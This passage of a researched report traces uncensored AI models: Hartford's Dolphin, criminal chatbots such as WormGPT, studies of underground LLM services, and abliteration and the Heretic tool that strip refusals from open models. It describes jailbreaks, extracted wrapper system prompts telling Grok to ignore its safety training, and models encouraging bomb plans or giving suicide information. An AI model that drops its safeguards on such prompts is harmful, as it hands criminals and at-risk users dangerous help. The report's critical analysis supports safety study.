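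Some developers who wanted limits also found them too strict. Open Assistant was a chatbot that 13,500 volunteers helped build in five months, and Kilcher was one of its founders. Its team lead told Thompson that an early safety system had blocked legitimate questions. The volunteers then disagreed about whether to have any limits, and one argued that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if a user told it to.

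Developers can address cases like the mayonnaise request by training models to refuse more sensibly, without giving up refusals altogether. Requests made for fiction or out of curiosity are harder. A novelist and a poisoner may type the same question, and the model can't tell them apart, so any rule will either obstruct the novelist or help the poisoner. Hartford considers only the harm to the novelist, while people who defend strict refusals often make the opposite mistake of ignoring it.

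Another of GPT-4's objections was that a compliant answer may be wrong. Its reply on Hartford's behalf, that accuracy is often subjective, is the weakest part of the exchange, because whether a vaccine is safe does not depend on who is asking. A model that never argues with its user will also tend to accept whatever a loaded question assumes. Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal described an example in a column that Low (2024) reposted as *Uncensored AIs Provide Anti-Woke Training Data Whether True Or Not*. A founder of FreedomGPT, a company offering unfiltered chatbots, asked its "Liberty" model what the government had lied about concerning the Covid vaccine, and it readily produced a list. ChatGPT demurred, and its answer to Mims was that public advice had changed as scientists learned more.

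### The toaster and the knife

Hartford's third reason, and the one people quote most, is ownership. "My toaster toasts when I want," he writes, and he expects a model on his own computer to answer his questions without arguing. He accepts that users are responsible for what they do with the answers, as they would be with a knife or a car.

This argument is strong for most of what people do on a computer. Few people would accept a word processor that blocked certain sentences. A local model also lets people work on private letters or confidential documents without sending them to a company.

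The comparisons help Hartford less than he supposes. GPT-4 first generated the objection that a toaster has no far-reaching effects on society, then a reply that we let people drive and punish those who break the rules. But drivers need licences, their cars carry number plates, and a court can take the car away. Nobody licenses or registers the users of a downloaded model, so holding them responsible depends on catching them afterwards.

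Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre, told NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* in 2026 that the encouragement these models offer worried him more than the information they provide. He described cheerful models with their refusals removed calling a plan to build a bomb a great idea, and imagined a lonely person hearing that. NPR's evidence of actual misuse is anecdotal. For example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

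The user may also be the person at risk. When 404 Media's reporter asked Dolphin about suicide, it first replied with a warning and a helpline number, but it gave harmful information when the reporter insisted. Hartford's rule about responsibility offers little protection to someone who asks that question in earnest.

Kilcher defended open chatbots by arguing that the harm comes from distributing what they write, which platforms like Twitter and Facebook can police. He told Thompson that he could keep 10,000 fake news articles on his hard drive and nobody would care. The argument is sound for propaganda, but by the same reasoning his own bots were harmful, because they distributed tens of thousands of posts on /pol/. The argument doesn't cover dangerous instructions, because a person can follow those without publishing anything.

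Hartford also thought resisting uncensored models was pointless. He compared them to the printing press and the car, which he said people might have delayed by "another decade or two" but could not have stopped. A delay that long would be well worth having if the technology were dangerous, but Hartford could not have caused one by holding back, because others had already uncensored Vicuna and the work took about a day.

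### Alignment as a separate layer

Hartford's last reason is technical. He wants alignment to be "composable", meaning that people can assemble it from separate parts. They would start with a model that follows instructions and has no built-in refusals, and each person or organisation would add its own values. The model card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored* describes this as the model's purpose and suggests adding the values with a LoRA adapter. Hartford told 404 Media that he did not oppose alignment but thought it belonged with "the service providers". Catholic charities, Planned Parenthood, Disney and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A could then each have a chatbot that suited them.

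He later built something close to this at Abacus AI, a San Francisco company. There he helped make Liberated Qwen from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Liberated Qwen answers any request, according to Mims. Its one constraint is that it gives priority to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model's operator can write. A business could use these to keep a customer-service bot on topic.

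Composable alignment makes sense for Disney, which will certainly add an alignment layer for legal and reputational reasons. A private user has no such reason to add one, and Hartford argues on grounds of ownership that nobody should make them. The design therefore addresses public chatbots, where he already agreed with his critics that some refusals were good, but not the private users they were worried about.

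Abacus AI's chief executive, Bindu Reddy, told Mims that even a model turned loose on the internet would be no more capable than an expert programmer, so existing defences against human attackers would hold. That was reasonable in 2024, but by May 2026 NPR was reporting that the best closed models were getting good at finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them, and that open-weight models were less than a year behind.

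### The reaction on Hugging Face

Users of the site mostly welcomed the models. On 8 May 2023, Delcos (2023) told Hartford in *You're doing gods work son* that he might be the best there was. A discussion headed *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL* was almost certainly a joke, since the poster threatened to call the "internet police" about "thought crimes". People who replied continued the joke or praised freedom from other people's values. One person complained of a refusal, then reported that the model needed "some reassurance" before complying.

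The serious complaint was about copyright. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers, and copies had leaked. Cautious builders published only a delta, a file of the differences between their weights and Meta's, which works only for people who already have LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, a user reported that Hartford had uploaded a complete model. Hartford replied that Meta would be filing takedown notices if it minded. He said he had meant to post a delta anyway, "out of respect, not legal obligation", and promised to switch that day.

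One of his defenders pointed out that dozens or even hundreds of other LLaMA models were on the site without complaint, and accused the reporter of really objecting to the removal of refusals. Other defenders were abusive. A Hugging Face employee named Meg closed the thread because of the personal attacks and said the company would investigate the original report.

Hartford's page listed the model under an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. He could not grant that licence for weights derived from Meta's. On 11 May, Ezi (2023) proposed in *update license* that the label be changed to "other", and the page for the smallest model now uses that label.

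Hugging Face had blocked GPT-4chan within four days, but WizardLM-13B-Uncensored was still on the site in July 2026. The company had adopted a content policy in the meantime, and Hartford's model was a less obvious candidate for removal. Unlike GPT-4chan, it did not reply to a greeting with racist abuse, and its maker had not used it to post messages to strangers. The site's users also supported him, whereas several of those discussing GPT-4chan had wanted it taken down.

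Companies that ran unfiltered models as an online service had more trouble. FreedomGPT's founders told Mims that people kept getting their chatbot to say offensive things and then complaining to the company hosting it. Several hosts dropped FreedomGPT without warning. The founders responded by letting the models run on users' computers in a shared network, which is much harder to shut down.

### Dolphin becomes ordinary software

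Later in 2023 Hartford got a grant from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, which had started funding open-source AI developers without asking for shares in return. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm paid for the computing he needed to finish Dolphin, an open version of a Microsoft research model called Orca. The firm had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he should thank it publicly.

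Hartford expanded Dolphin into a family of models by applying the same treatment to new releases. When Mistral published its Mixtral model that December, he released an uncensored version within about a week, according to DailyAI's *Dolphin Mixtral* (2023). By 2026 he had published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, including compressed copies.

The 10a Labs survey found Dolphin in 499 of the 1,643 applications it catalogued, or 30 percent. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* attributes this mainly to Ollama, which includes Dolphin in its standard library and lets developers add it to a program with one command. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Many developers probably chose Dolphin because it was the easiest uncensored model to get, whether or not they had heard of Hartford's essay.

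The figure counts programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and is a poor measure of how many people use them. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a like) in total, or roughly seven each. A rival family of uncensored models appeared in only 109 programs, but these had 4,264 of the stars. An AI model sorted the programs, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

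The applications only partly resemble what Hartford had in mind. General chatbots make up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16 percent each. Another 92 applications are for sexual roleplay or stories, which he had explicitly defended. Models for particular faiths or political parties don't appear among the main categories, though some may be counted among the general chatbots. One GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on the Dolphin version of Mixtral. According to 10a Labs, developers of tools like these don't change the model further but supply the criminal purpose through prompts, connections to other software and interface design.

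Venice.ai then paid for its own Dolphin model, the version of Mistral-Small-24B described earlier. The company sells 144 models on one price list, which includes GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini as well as uncensored models. One of the uncensored models costs 20 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either Venice's service or its Dolphin model, including coding assistants, chatbots and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

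## WormGPT and other models sold for crime

By June 2023, a user of HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, was advertising a chatbot called WormGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". He went by "Last" and charged for access, whereas Kilcher and Hartford had put their models online for anyone to download.

Krebs on Security (2023), the investigative journalist Brian Krebs's website, identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. The forum lets members look up one another's past account names. Krebs searched for Last's oldest one and found a TikTok account, which led to an Instagram account in Morais's name. Morais was happy to talk, and said that other coders had done about two thirds of the work and that roughly 200 customers had paid. He had previously sold malicious software as Last, including a program for stealing data.

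Reports of WormGPT's price vary. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year, or about €5,000 for a private installation. Big Think reports that 200 users paid €500 or more a month, which would total at least €100,000 a month, far more than anyone has traced. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of language-model services sold to criminals, found two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses, which received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. WormGPT may have had other addresses, so this is a minimum.

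### What he advertised and what people saw

Last promised fast answers of any length, private conversations and help with any crime a hacker could think of. He told one forum member that malware written by WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs.

Morais told Krebs that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, the open-weight model that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, he also claimed to have fine-tuned it on confidential data about malware. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports this training as fact, but the claim comes from Morais, who was selling the model and kept the data secret. GPT-J is a base model, so if Morais did use it, he had no refusals to remove. He said that apart from its big dataset, WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a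 prompt worded to get around a model's safety training).

In the best-known test of WormGPT, in July 2023, the security firm SlashNext asked it for a single email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the result "remarkably persuasive", but two readers who saw it on Krebs's site thought it had the usual warning signs of a scam. The test did not cover malware, so it is no evidence for the antivirus claim.

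Some customers praised WormGPT in the forum thread, but ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes one who called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and found it just as restrictive. Others paid and received nothing, including Lin and colleagues, who therefore never tested it. WormGPT evidently existed and could write a fraudulent email, but there is little public evidence that it could do much more.

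### "Uncensored, not blackhat"

More than 100 news sites eventually covered WormGPT. At the end of July, its Telegram channel complained that the press had misrepresented it: "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" The channel said it had used "blackhat", slang for criminal hacking, in its name only as a joke.

Morais told Krebs that the service now blocked questions about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child pornography, ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking invoice fraud. He listed legitimate uses, such as setting up firewalls and fixing security holes in his own website. He said that he had started selling criminal products in 2019, after turning to hacking forums to help his parents with money, and that he wanted to go straight.

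Hartford could have made much the same case, and a model that writes code without refusing does have legitimate uses. But Hartford had not advertised his models to criminals. In late July, while protests were appearing on the channel, Last was still recommending WormGPT on the forum for writing malware that antivirus programs would miss. With the new restrictions, he was also deciding what his customers could ask, as the companies he had mocked did.

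Krebs published the interview on 8 August 2023. WormGPT closed the same day, according to Simonovich, and its makers blamed excessive media attention. Simonovich infers from this that they wanted to stay anonymous and feared legal trouble. That is plausible, but Morais had spoken freely to Krebs, and the bad publicity had begun weeks earlier. Baron and Wojtyla (2024), in *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, describe Morais's closing message as an attempt to avoid liability for what customers had done. Big Think reports that nobody charged him with a crime and that it is unclear whether his customers did any damage.

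### What the rival services ran on

WormGPT soon had many competitors. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 adverts for 14 services. They also found 198 free chatbots on two ordinary sites where people publish chatbots, one of them Quora's Poe. These chatbots would write malware, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) or fake websites.

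The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven and getting two as free samples. They identified the underlying models by reading source code and watching network traffic. Three services hid which models they used, so the team trained a classifier to recognise six likely candidates from their answers. The classifier was correct about 87 percent of the time, and its results matched the other evidence.

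Most sellers had not built a model. Of the seven paid services whose model the team could identify, six sent their customers' requests to OpenAI. Some used older OpenAI models that refused little, and others added a jailbreak to GPT-3.5. Among the free chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5, 22 used other models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and only two used an open-weight model. So in 2023 this trade depended far more on weak safeguards at large companies than on people like Hartford.

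The products were mostly poor. Researchers gave each one 31 criminal requests, three times each. For EscapeGPT, the best service, 67 percent of the answers to malware requests contained code that would compile, and the antivirus scanners the researchers used flagged none of it. Price was not a reliable sign of quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and scored 22 percent, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and scored 57 percent.

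The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software and got 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled but none succeeded. Many of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven of the programs from this experiment did work on a training site that is vulnerable by design.

The phishing emails did no better. The 83 participants in one test recognised 78 percent of the emails from these services as phishing, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. Participants also wrongly suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, and could not see the senders' addresses, which often reveal a scam. These results apply to the models of 2023, and today's are much better at writing code.

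OpenAI retired its older models on 4 January 2024, and three of the nine services stopped working. Two more had lost their websites by March.

### A brand name for wrappers

Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. In 2024 Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* found shops selling an "original", an "advanced" and an "ultimate" version. By then, according to TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, criminals seemed to have given up training their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones. Baron and Wojtyla describe buyers who noticed this when supposedly criminal chatbots refused to help with a crime in language that sounded like ChatGPT's.

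Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, tested two products that went on sale as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025. Both wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing passwords. He then used jailbreaks to extract the sellers' system prompts from the chatbots. The newer product was a wrapper, a program that passes requests to somebody else's model, in this case xAI's Grok. Its system prompt instructed Grok to ignore its safety training. A few days later the seller had added an instruction not to reveal the system prompt, and Simonovich extracted that as well.

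The older product's leaked instructions included a rule against answering like "the standard Mixtral model". When pressed, it also gave technical details that match Mixtral, but chatbots often describe themselves wrongly, so the instructions are better evidence. Simonovich thinks the seller probably also fine-tuned the model on criminal material, but he offers no direct evidence.

Another WormGPT went on sale in September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. When Unit 42 asked it for a script to lock every PDF on a Windows computer, it produced one, along with a ransom note. Unit 42 calls the product "purpose-built", but reports that its makers won't say whether they trained a model or jailbroke one. A free competitor is advertised as custom-built, although its creator's weekly update to users mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude".

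The criminal tools in the 2026 survey by 10a Labs also relied on prompts and added software rather than new models. There are exceptions. For example, paid access to a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 appeared that year.

### Finding 11,598 uncensored models

Three of the four *Malla* researchers next looked for open-weight models that criminals could use, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team could not test all of the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, and many model cards don't mention safety training. But the cards often list what the maker built the model from. For example, one card didn't mention refusals but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material. When the team tested that model, it answered 93 percent of harmful requests.

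The team collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and 1,309 datasets. They drew these as a network, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever people had made from it. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as safety-trained, and 171 of the datasets. A program called a graph attention network then learned to label the rest. It starts by turning each item's description and stated origins into a list of numbers, h. For an item v, it combines the lists of the neighbouring items u:

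h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

W is a table of numbers that the program learns in training. Each α is one neighbour's share of attention, and the shares for an item add up to 1. The h′ for a model made from an uncensored model and a toxic dataset therefore reflects both, and a final step converts h′ into a probability that the model is uncensored.

The program was right 99 percent of the time on labelled models that were new to it, compared with 74 percent for a simple keyword search. The labels were based on descriptions by makers and directories, so the researchers also tested how some of the models behaved. They sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled safety-trained. The models labelled uncensored answered 69 percent of the requests, compared with 23 percent for those labelled safety-trained.

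The program labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, more than three times the 3,471 that 10a Labs counted, largely because it included copies. About three quarters are compressed versions of other models, and only 548 were made by abliteration. The total also includes base models that never had safety training, such as GPT-J and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has almost 20 million downloads, more than any other model on the list. The total is a fair estimate of how many models on the site will answer harmful requests, but it greatly overstates how many people set out to make one.

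There is also less evidence of criminal use than the total suggests. The researchers confirmed that 52 websites ran on these models. Of those, 37 offered sexual role-play, which the researchers class as malicious although much of it is legal, and 10 offered help with hacking or malware. The researchers also found 229 applications on GitHub and classed only 14 (6 percent) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs classed a quarter of its own, larger collection as malicious.

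Some of the role-play was illegal. One site with more than 14,000 active users hosted prompts involding child sexual abuse. Its operator had begun removing them, but users found new wordings. Subscriptions started at $19.99 a month. Two of the site's models, "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", were versions of Hartford's Dolphin.

### What a seller has to lose

People who sell to criminals need their customers' trust, which on a forum comes from a long record under one name. Last's account dated from January 2021, which helped him sell but also helped Krebs find him. Most of his competitors had opened their accounts after February 2023, apparently just to advertise these products, so they were harder to trace but buyers had less reason to believe them. Hartford didn't face this trade-off, because he published under his own name and gained a reputation and a grant from it.

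Taking money also leaves evidence, because anyone can look up payments to a known Bitcoin address. Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT's income this way. Sellers also rely on web hosts and payment companies that can drop them, though these companies don't always do so. WormGPT's online shop was still up in June 2024, ten months after the service closed. If a seller's product is a wrapper around a model run by another company, that company can cancel the seller's account.

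Advertising a model for crime creates a legal risk. Someone who publishes a model for novelists and security researchers can say that criminals misused it, but Last had told customers they could break the law with WormGPT, so a prosecutor could have used his words as evidence of intent. His disclaimer that he was "not responsible" for "bad stuff" would probably not have helped him much.

Bad publicity could close WormGPT because customers depended on Morais to keep it running. The publicity would have had much less effect if he had published the weights. Some forum members no longer rely on sellers. *Consiglieres* reports 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run a free model at home instead of paying for one.

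## Abliteration and Heretic: removing refusals without retraining

Hartford removed refusals by retraining a model on filtered examples. Since 2024 people have had a cheaper method, abliteration, which came out of research into how language models work and edits a trained model's weights directly. For a year and a half it was a hobby for people who could follow some of the mathematics, until a program called Heretic automated it in November 2025.

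### A direction for refusal

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers, usually several thousand in each. Each layer of the network reads a list and adds something to it. One can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is an arrow in that space. If x is the list and r is an arrow of length one, then r · x measures how far x extends along the arrow. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r · x = 3. Erasing the direction means setting that amount to zero, which turns x into (0, 4).

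*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported a direction of this kind for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Harmful requests produced much more activity along this direction than harmless ones.

The direction might accompany refusals rather than cause them, so the researchers tested what happened when they changed it. When they erased the direction while a model was running, the model answered most of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Adding activity along the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. One of Google's Gemma models would no longer list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. The effect worked both ways in every model they tried, which is strong evidence that this direction controls refusal.

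The finding also helped explain a kind of jailbreak in which adding a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request makes the model comply. In the small model the researchers examined, the gibberish suppressed activity along the refusal direction, so the later layers received a signal much like that of a harmless request.

After the edit, Meta's Llama 2 models still refused most harmful requests if they were also given Meta's standard safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, and said that it might really represent something like harm or danger.

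Later work suggests that they were right to be careful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the network's activity still marks the request as harmful. If abliteration works in the same way, an abliterated model can still represent harmful and harmless requests differently, but the difference no longer affects whether it answers.

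*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, some made on safety grounds and others because the request was too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each group had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing bad requests and refusing good ones. The researchers explain this by saying that all the groups share a core of internal features, while other features shape the style of the refusal. A single direction is therefore too simple to explain the whole mechanism, though the idea was accurate enough to build a tool on.

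### From a forum post to Heretic

Arditi and colleagues first described their finding in April 2024 in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In the same post, they noted that a simple change to the weights would have the same effect as erasing the direction each time the model ran. After the change, the network can no longer produce activity along that direction. Finding the direction requires a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones to compare, but no examples of harmful answers and no retraining. In their June paper, they put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, compared with up to $200 for the LoRA training described earlier on a model of that size.

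Hobbyists soon took up the method. One, known as FailSpy, packaged it as a software library, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning engineer, popularised it in a tutorial. They called it abliteration, combining "obliteration" with "ablation", a researcher's word for removing part of a system to see what the part does. It remained a minority method for some time, accounting for only about one in 20 of the models that the *Consiglieres* study labelled as uncensored in 2025.

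Until late 2025, abliterating a model took some programming and some knowledge of how its layers work. Heretic, which the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published on the code-sharing site GitHub, automates the process, so users no longer need either. NPR reports that it takes two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be work for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He exaggerates how rare the skill was, since hobbyists had been publishing abliterated models for more than a year, and a $400 laptop could handle only a small model.

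Heretic also cut most of the delay between a model's release and the appearance of an uncensored version. According to the law firm Akerman, Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

By 2026 the hobbyists' term was also a company's name. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that was founded in 2025 and advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

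### How much of the rise Heretic explains

The best figures on Heretic's effect come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in which 10a Labs counted about 89 new uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The counts exclude compressed copies of existing models. No models made with Heretic were published in October 2025. In November there were 132, or 55.5 percent of that month's total, and in the first quarter of 2026 the share was 54 percent.

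Other methods still accounted for nearly half the output. If Heretic's share was about 54 percent throughout, people made roughly 183 models a month with it and 155 without it, and even the 155 is well above the old average of 89. On this arithmetic, Heretic's models make up about three quarters of the increase.

Heretic's true contribution could be smaller, because some of its users would have abliterated models the old way or fine-tuned them if Weidmann had never written it. There were also more open-weight models to start from, especially Alibaba's Qwen family, and an average over 22 months hides any growth that was already under way. Heretic's contribution could also be larger, because it may have been used to make some of the 21 percent of originals with no indication of method, or some of another 17 percent that mention abliteration but no particular tool.

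November 2025 is the most informative month. Of an estimated 238 models, 132 were made with Heretic and about 106 in other ways. The second figure is only slightly above the earlier average, so production by other methods had neither taken off already nor collapsed as people changed tools. Nearly all of that month's jump came from models made with a program that nobody had used in October, which makes it hard to explain the jump by anything other than Heretic.

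10a Labs writes that Heretic increased the number of producers from roughly 640 to over 1,055. These appear to be running totals, which can only go up, because 1,055 is also its total for the whole period from January 2024 to March 2026. The rate at which new producers arrived is a better measure. It roughly tripled, from an estimated 29 a month before Heretic (about 640 in 22 months) to 92 a month after it (about 415 in four and a half months).

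Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About half published only one, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning. One user covered 72 model families in 79 days. This makes sense because Heretic is automated, so a second model takes hardly more effort than the first, whereas each round of fine-tuning takes more work and computing.

Releasing more uncensored models does not necessarily lead more people to use them. 10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub applications built around uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before Heretic could have affected it. Application developers already had plenty of uncensored models, so one more version of Qwen made little difference.

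NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The 2026 figure probably includes many compressed copies, since it far exceeds 10a Labs' count of original uncensored models of every kind.

### What changes besides the refusals

Makers of abliterated models advertise the edit as surgical, and outsiders often repeat this. Akerman, for example, told its clients that the edited model "retains its full capabilities". The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues gives that claim some support, since most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed after the edit.

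TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions that Kilcher used to promote GPT-4chan, was the exception. Scores on it fell consistently after abliteration, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest models of the families tested. This is probably because many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and quack medicine, which are close to subjects that safety training covers. Removing a model's caution about dangerous requests could easily change its answers to these questions too.

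Newer models may lose more. An enthusiast compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated version that had been downloaded more than 200,000 times. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell only from 84.4 to 83.8 percent. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent, or about 47 of the 817 questions. The enthusiast had expected most of this loss to come from careless editing, but after abliterating Qwen3.5-27B again with more care, still measured a loss of about 41 questions. This is one person's measurement of one model, but it suggests that more careful editing won't prevent most of the loss.

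A model's TruthfulQA score may fall because it picks popular myths more readily, even if it still has the facts. Someone asking about a vaccine or a detox diet is more likely to get a false answer whether or not the model has lost the facts.

Unlike these tests, which measure what a model gets right, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) measured how a model decides when nobody could know the right answer. Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. He had four models each act as the fund's research director and predict whether a share would go up or down. Two were original models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the other two were abliterated versions of them by a single maker. All four received identical instructions, analysts' briefings and debate transcripts. Each model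 made every prediction five times, for 60 companies over 18 weeks, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

Fafuła chose this task because weekly share price movements are close to random. No model showed any skill at predicting them. If neither version of a model can beat chance, a consistent difference between their decisions must come from their inclinations. The two original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

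Even so, the abliterated models behaved differently. Each had to write one sentence arguing against its own decision, and the last two rows of the table are about those sentences.

| Measure | Gemma 4, change | Qwen3, change |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
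| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The optimism is the firmest result, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting any data. Allowing for chance, the plausible range for the gap is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Both versions of each model were tested on the same market, so the rise in prices over most of the period can't explain the gap. The abliterated models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

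The other results are weaker. A second registered prediction, that abliteration would make answers with very low confidence rarer, failed because there were hardly any to begin with. Fafuła fixed his list of uncertainty words only after seeing the data. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, although the share of its answers with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 percent. Still, Qwen's confidence clearly rose and Gemma's did not, so a user can't predict from one abliterated model how another will behave.

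Fafuła also found that such comparisons can easily go wrong. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that model's first run and repeated it with the correct file. In an earlier pilot study, abliteration had appeared to remove doubt, but the two versions had been compressed with different software, and the cleaner data partly reversed that result. People who download these models get the same faulty files and usually don't check them.

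The study covers one task, in Polish, with one role and one maker's edits. It also has no control that edits the same models along an unrelated direction, so it is unclear whether optimism is tied to refusal in particular or whether almost any edit of this size would shift a model's decisions. The first explanation would fit the Harvard group's account of toxicity, in which directions overlap and suppressing one disturbs others. Either way, the claim that only refusals change is wrong for these two models.

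A novelist who uses an abliterated model to write a convincing murder scene will probably never notice this. It matters more to someone who relies on the model's judgement to screen loan applications or manage purchases, because that judgement may differ from the original model's in ways that nobody has measured.

### Who should be able to do this

Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". This is close to Hartford's toaster argument, and the measurements above give a new reason to doubt it. Fafuła thinks the optimism could be part of a more general shift towards agreeableness. If so, it would fit what the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter described, a cheerful model praising a plan to build a bomb, which a search engine would not do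 even if it returned dangerous pages.

Weidmann also objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what models may say and creates "a stifling intellectual climate". His larger worry is that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, the people who are powerful now will stay powerful forever.

This is a better argument than the one about tools, because some institutions do have legitimate uses for models without refusals. Hunter said that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks, and Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research. A journalist or a small security firm could reasonably want the same. But the argument depends heavily on what the model refuses. Political opinions and answers to embarrassing questions about the powerful might help citizens hold a government to account, but it is much harder to see how instructions for explosives would. Heretic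 doesn't distinguish between these kinds of refusal. It also doesn't reduce the other advantages of large companies, which have more computing power and keep their best models closed.

Arditi and colleagues, who found the refusal direction, acknowledged in their paper that the method made it slightly easier to remove refusals from an open-weight model. But they did not think it much changed the overall risk of releasing such models, because people already knew fine-tuning could do the same. They judged that the models of the time probably posed little danger, though they warned that this could change soon as models improved. They also thought publishing was useful because policymakers who believed safety training would survive a model's release needed to know how fragile it was.

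The evidence since then suggests that the researchers were roughly right about the paper, though their judgment would have been wrong for Heretic, the tool that others built on it. Producers published only 89 uncensored models a month in the period that includes the first year and a half after the paper, and many of those came from fine-tuning. The sharp rise came after Heretic. Weidmann's program depends on the researchers' idea, so one could hold them responsible for that rise too, though the mathematics is simple and somebody else would probably have found the direction before long. The warning was also useful to people trying to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

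Critics of Heretic accept that experts could always remove a model's refusals, but say it matters how many people can do it. Kurenkov had made the same point about GPT-4chan. Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum asking how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommending Heretic. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how easily people could get this software on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are ordinary public websites, not black markets, which makes the software even easier to get than Ogles suggested.

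The critics' argument does not account for the uncensored models that were already available. A would-be scammer could download Dolphin or one of hundreds of others without using Heretic, so making refusals easier to remove changes little for that person.

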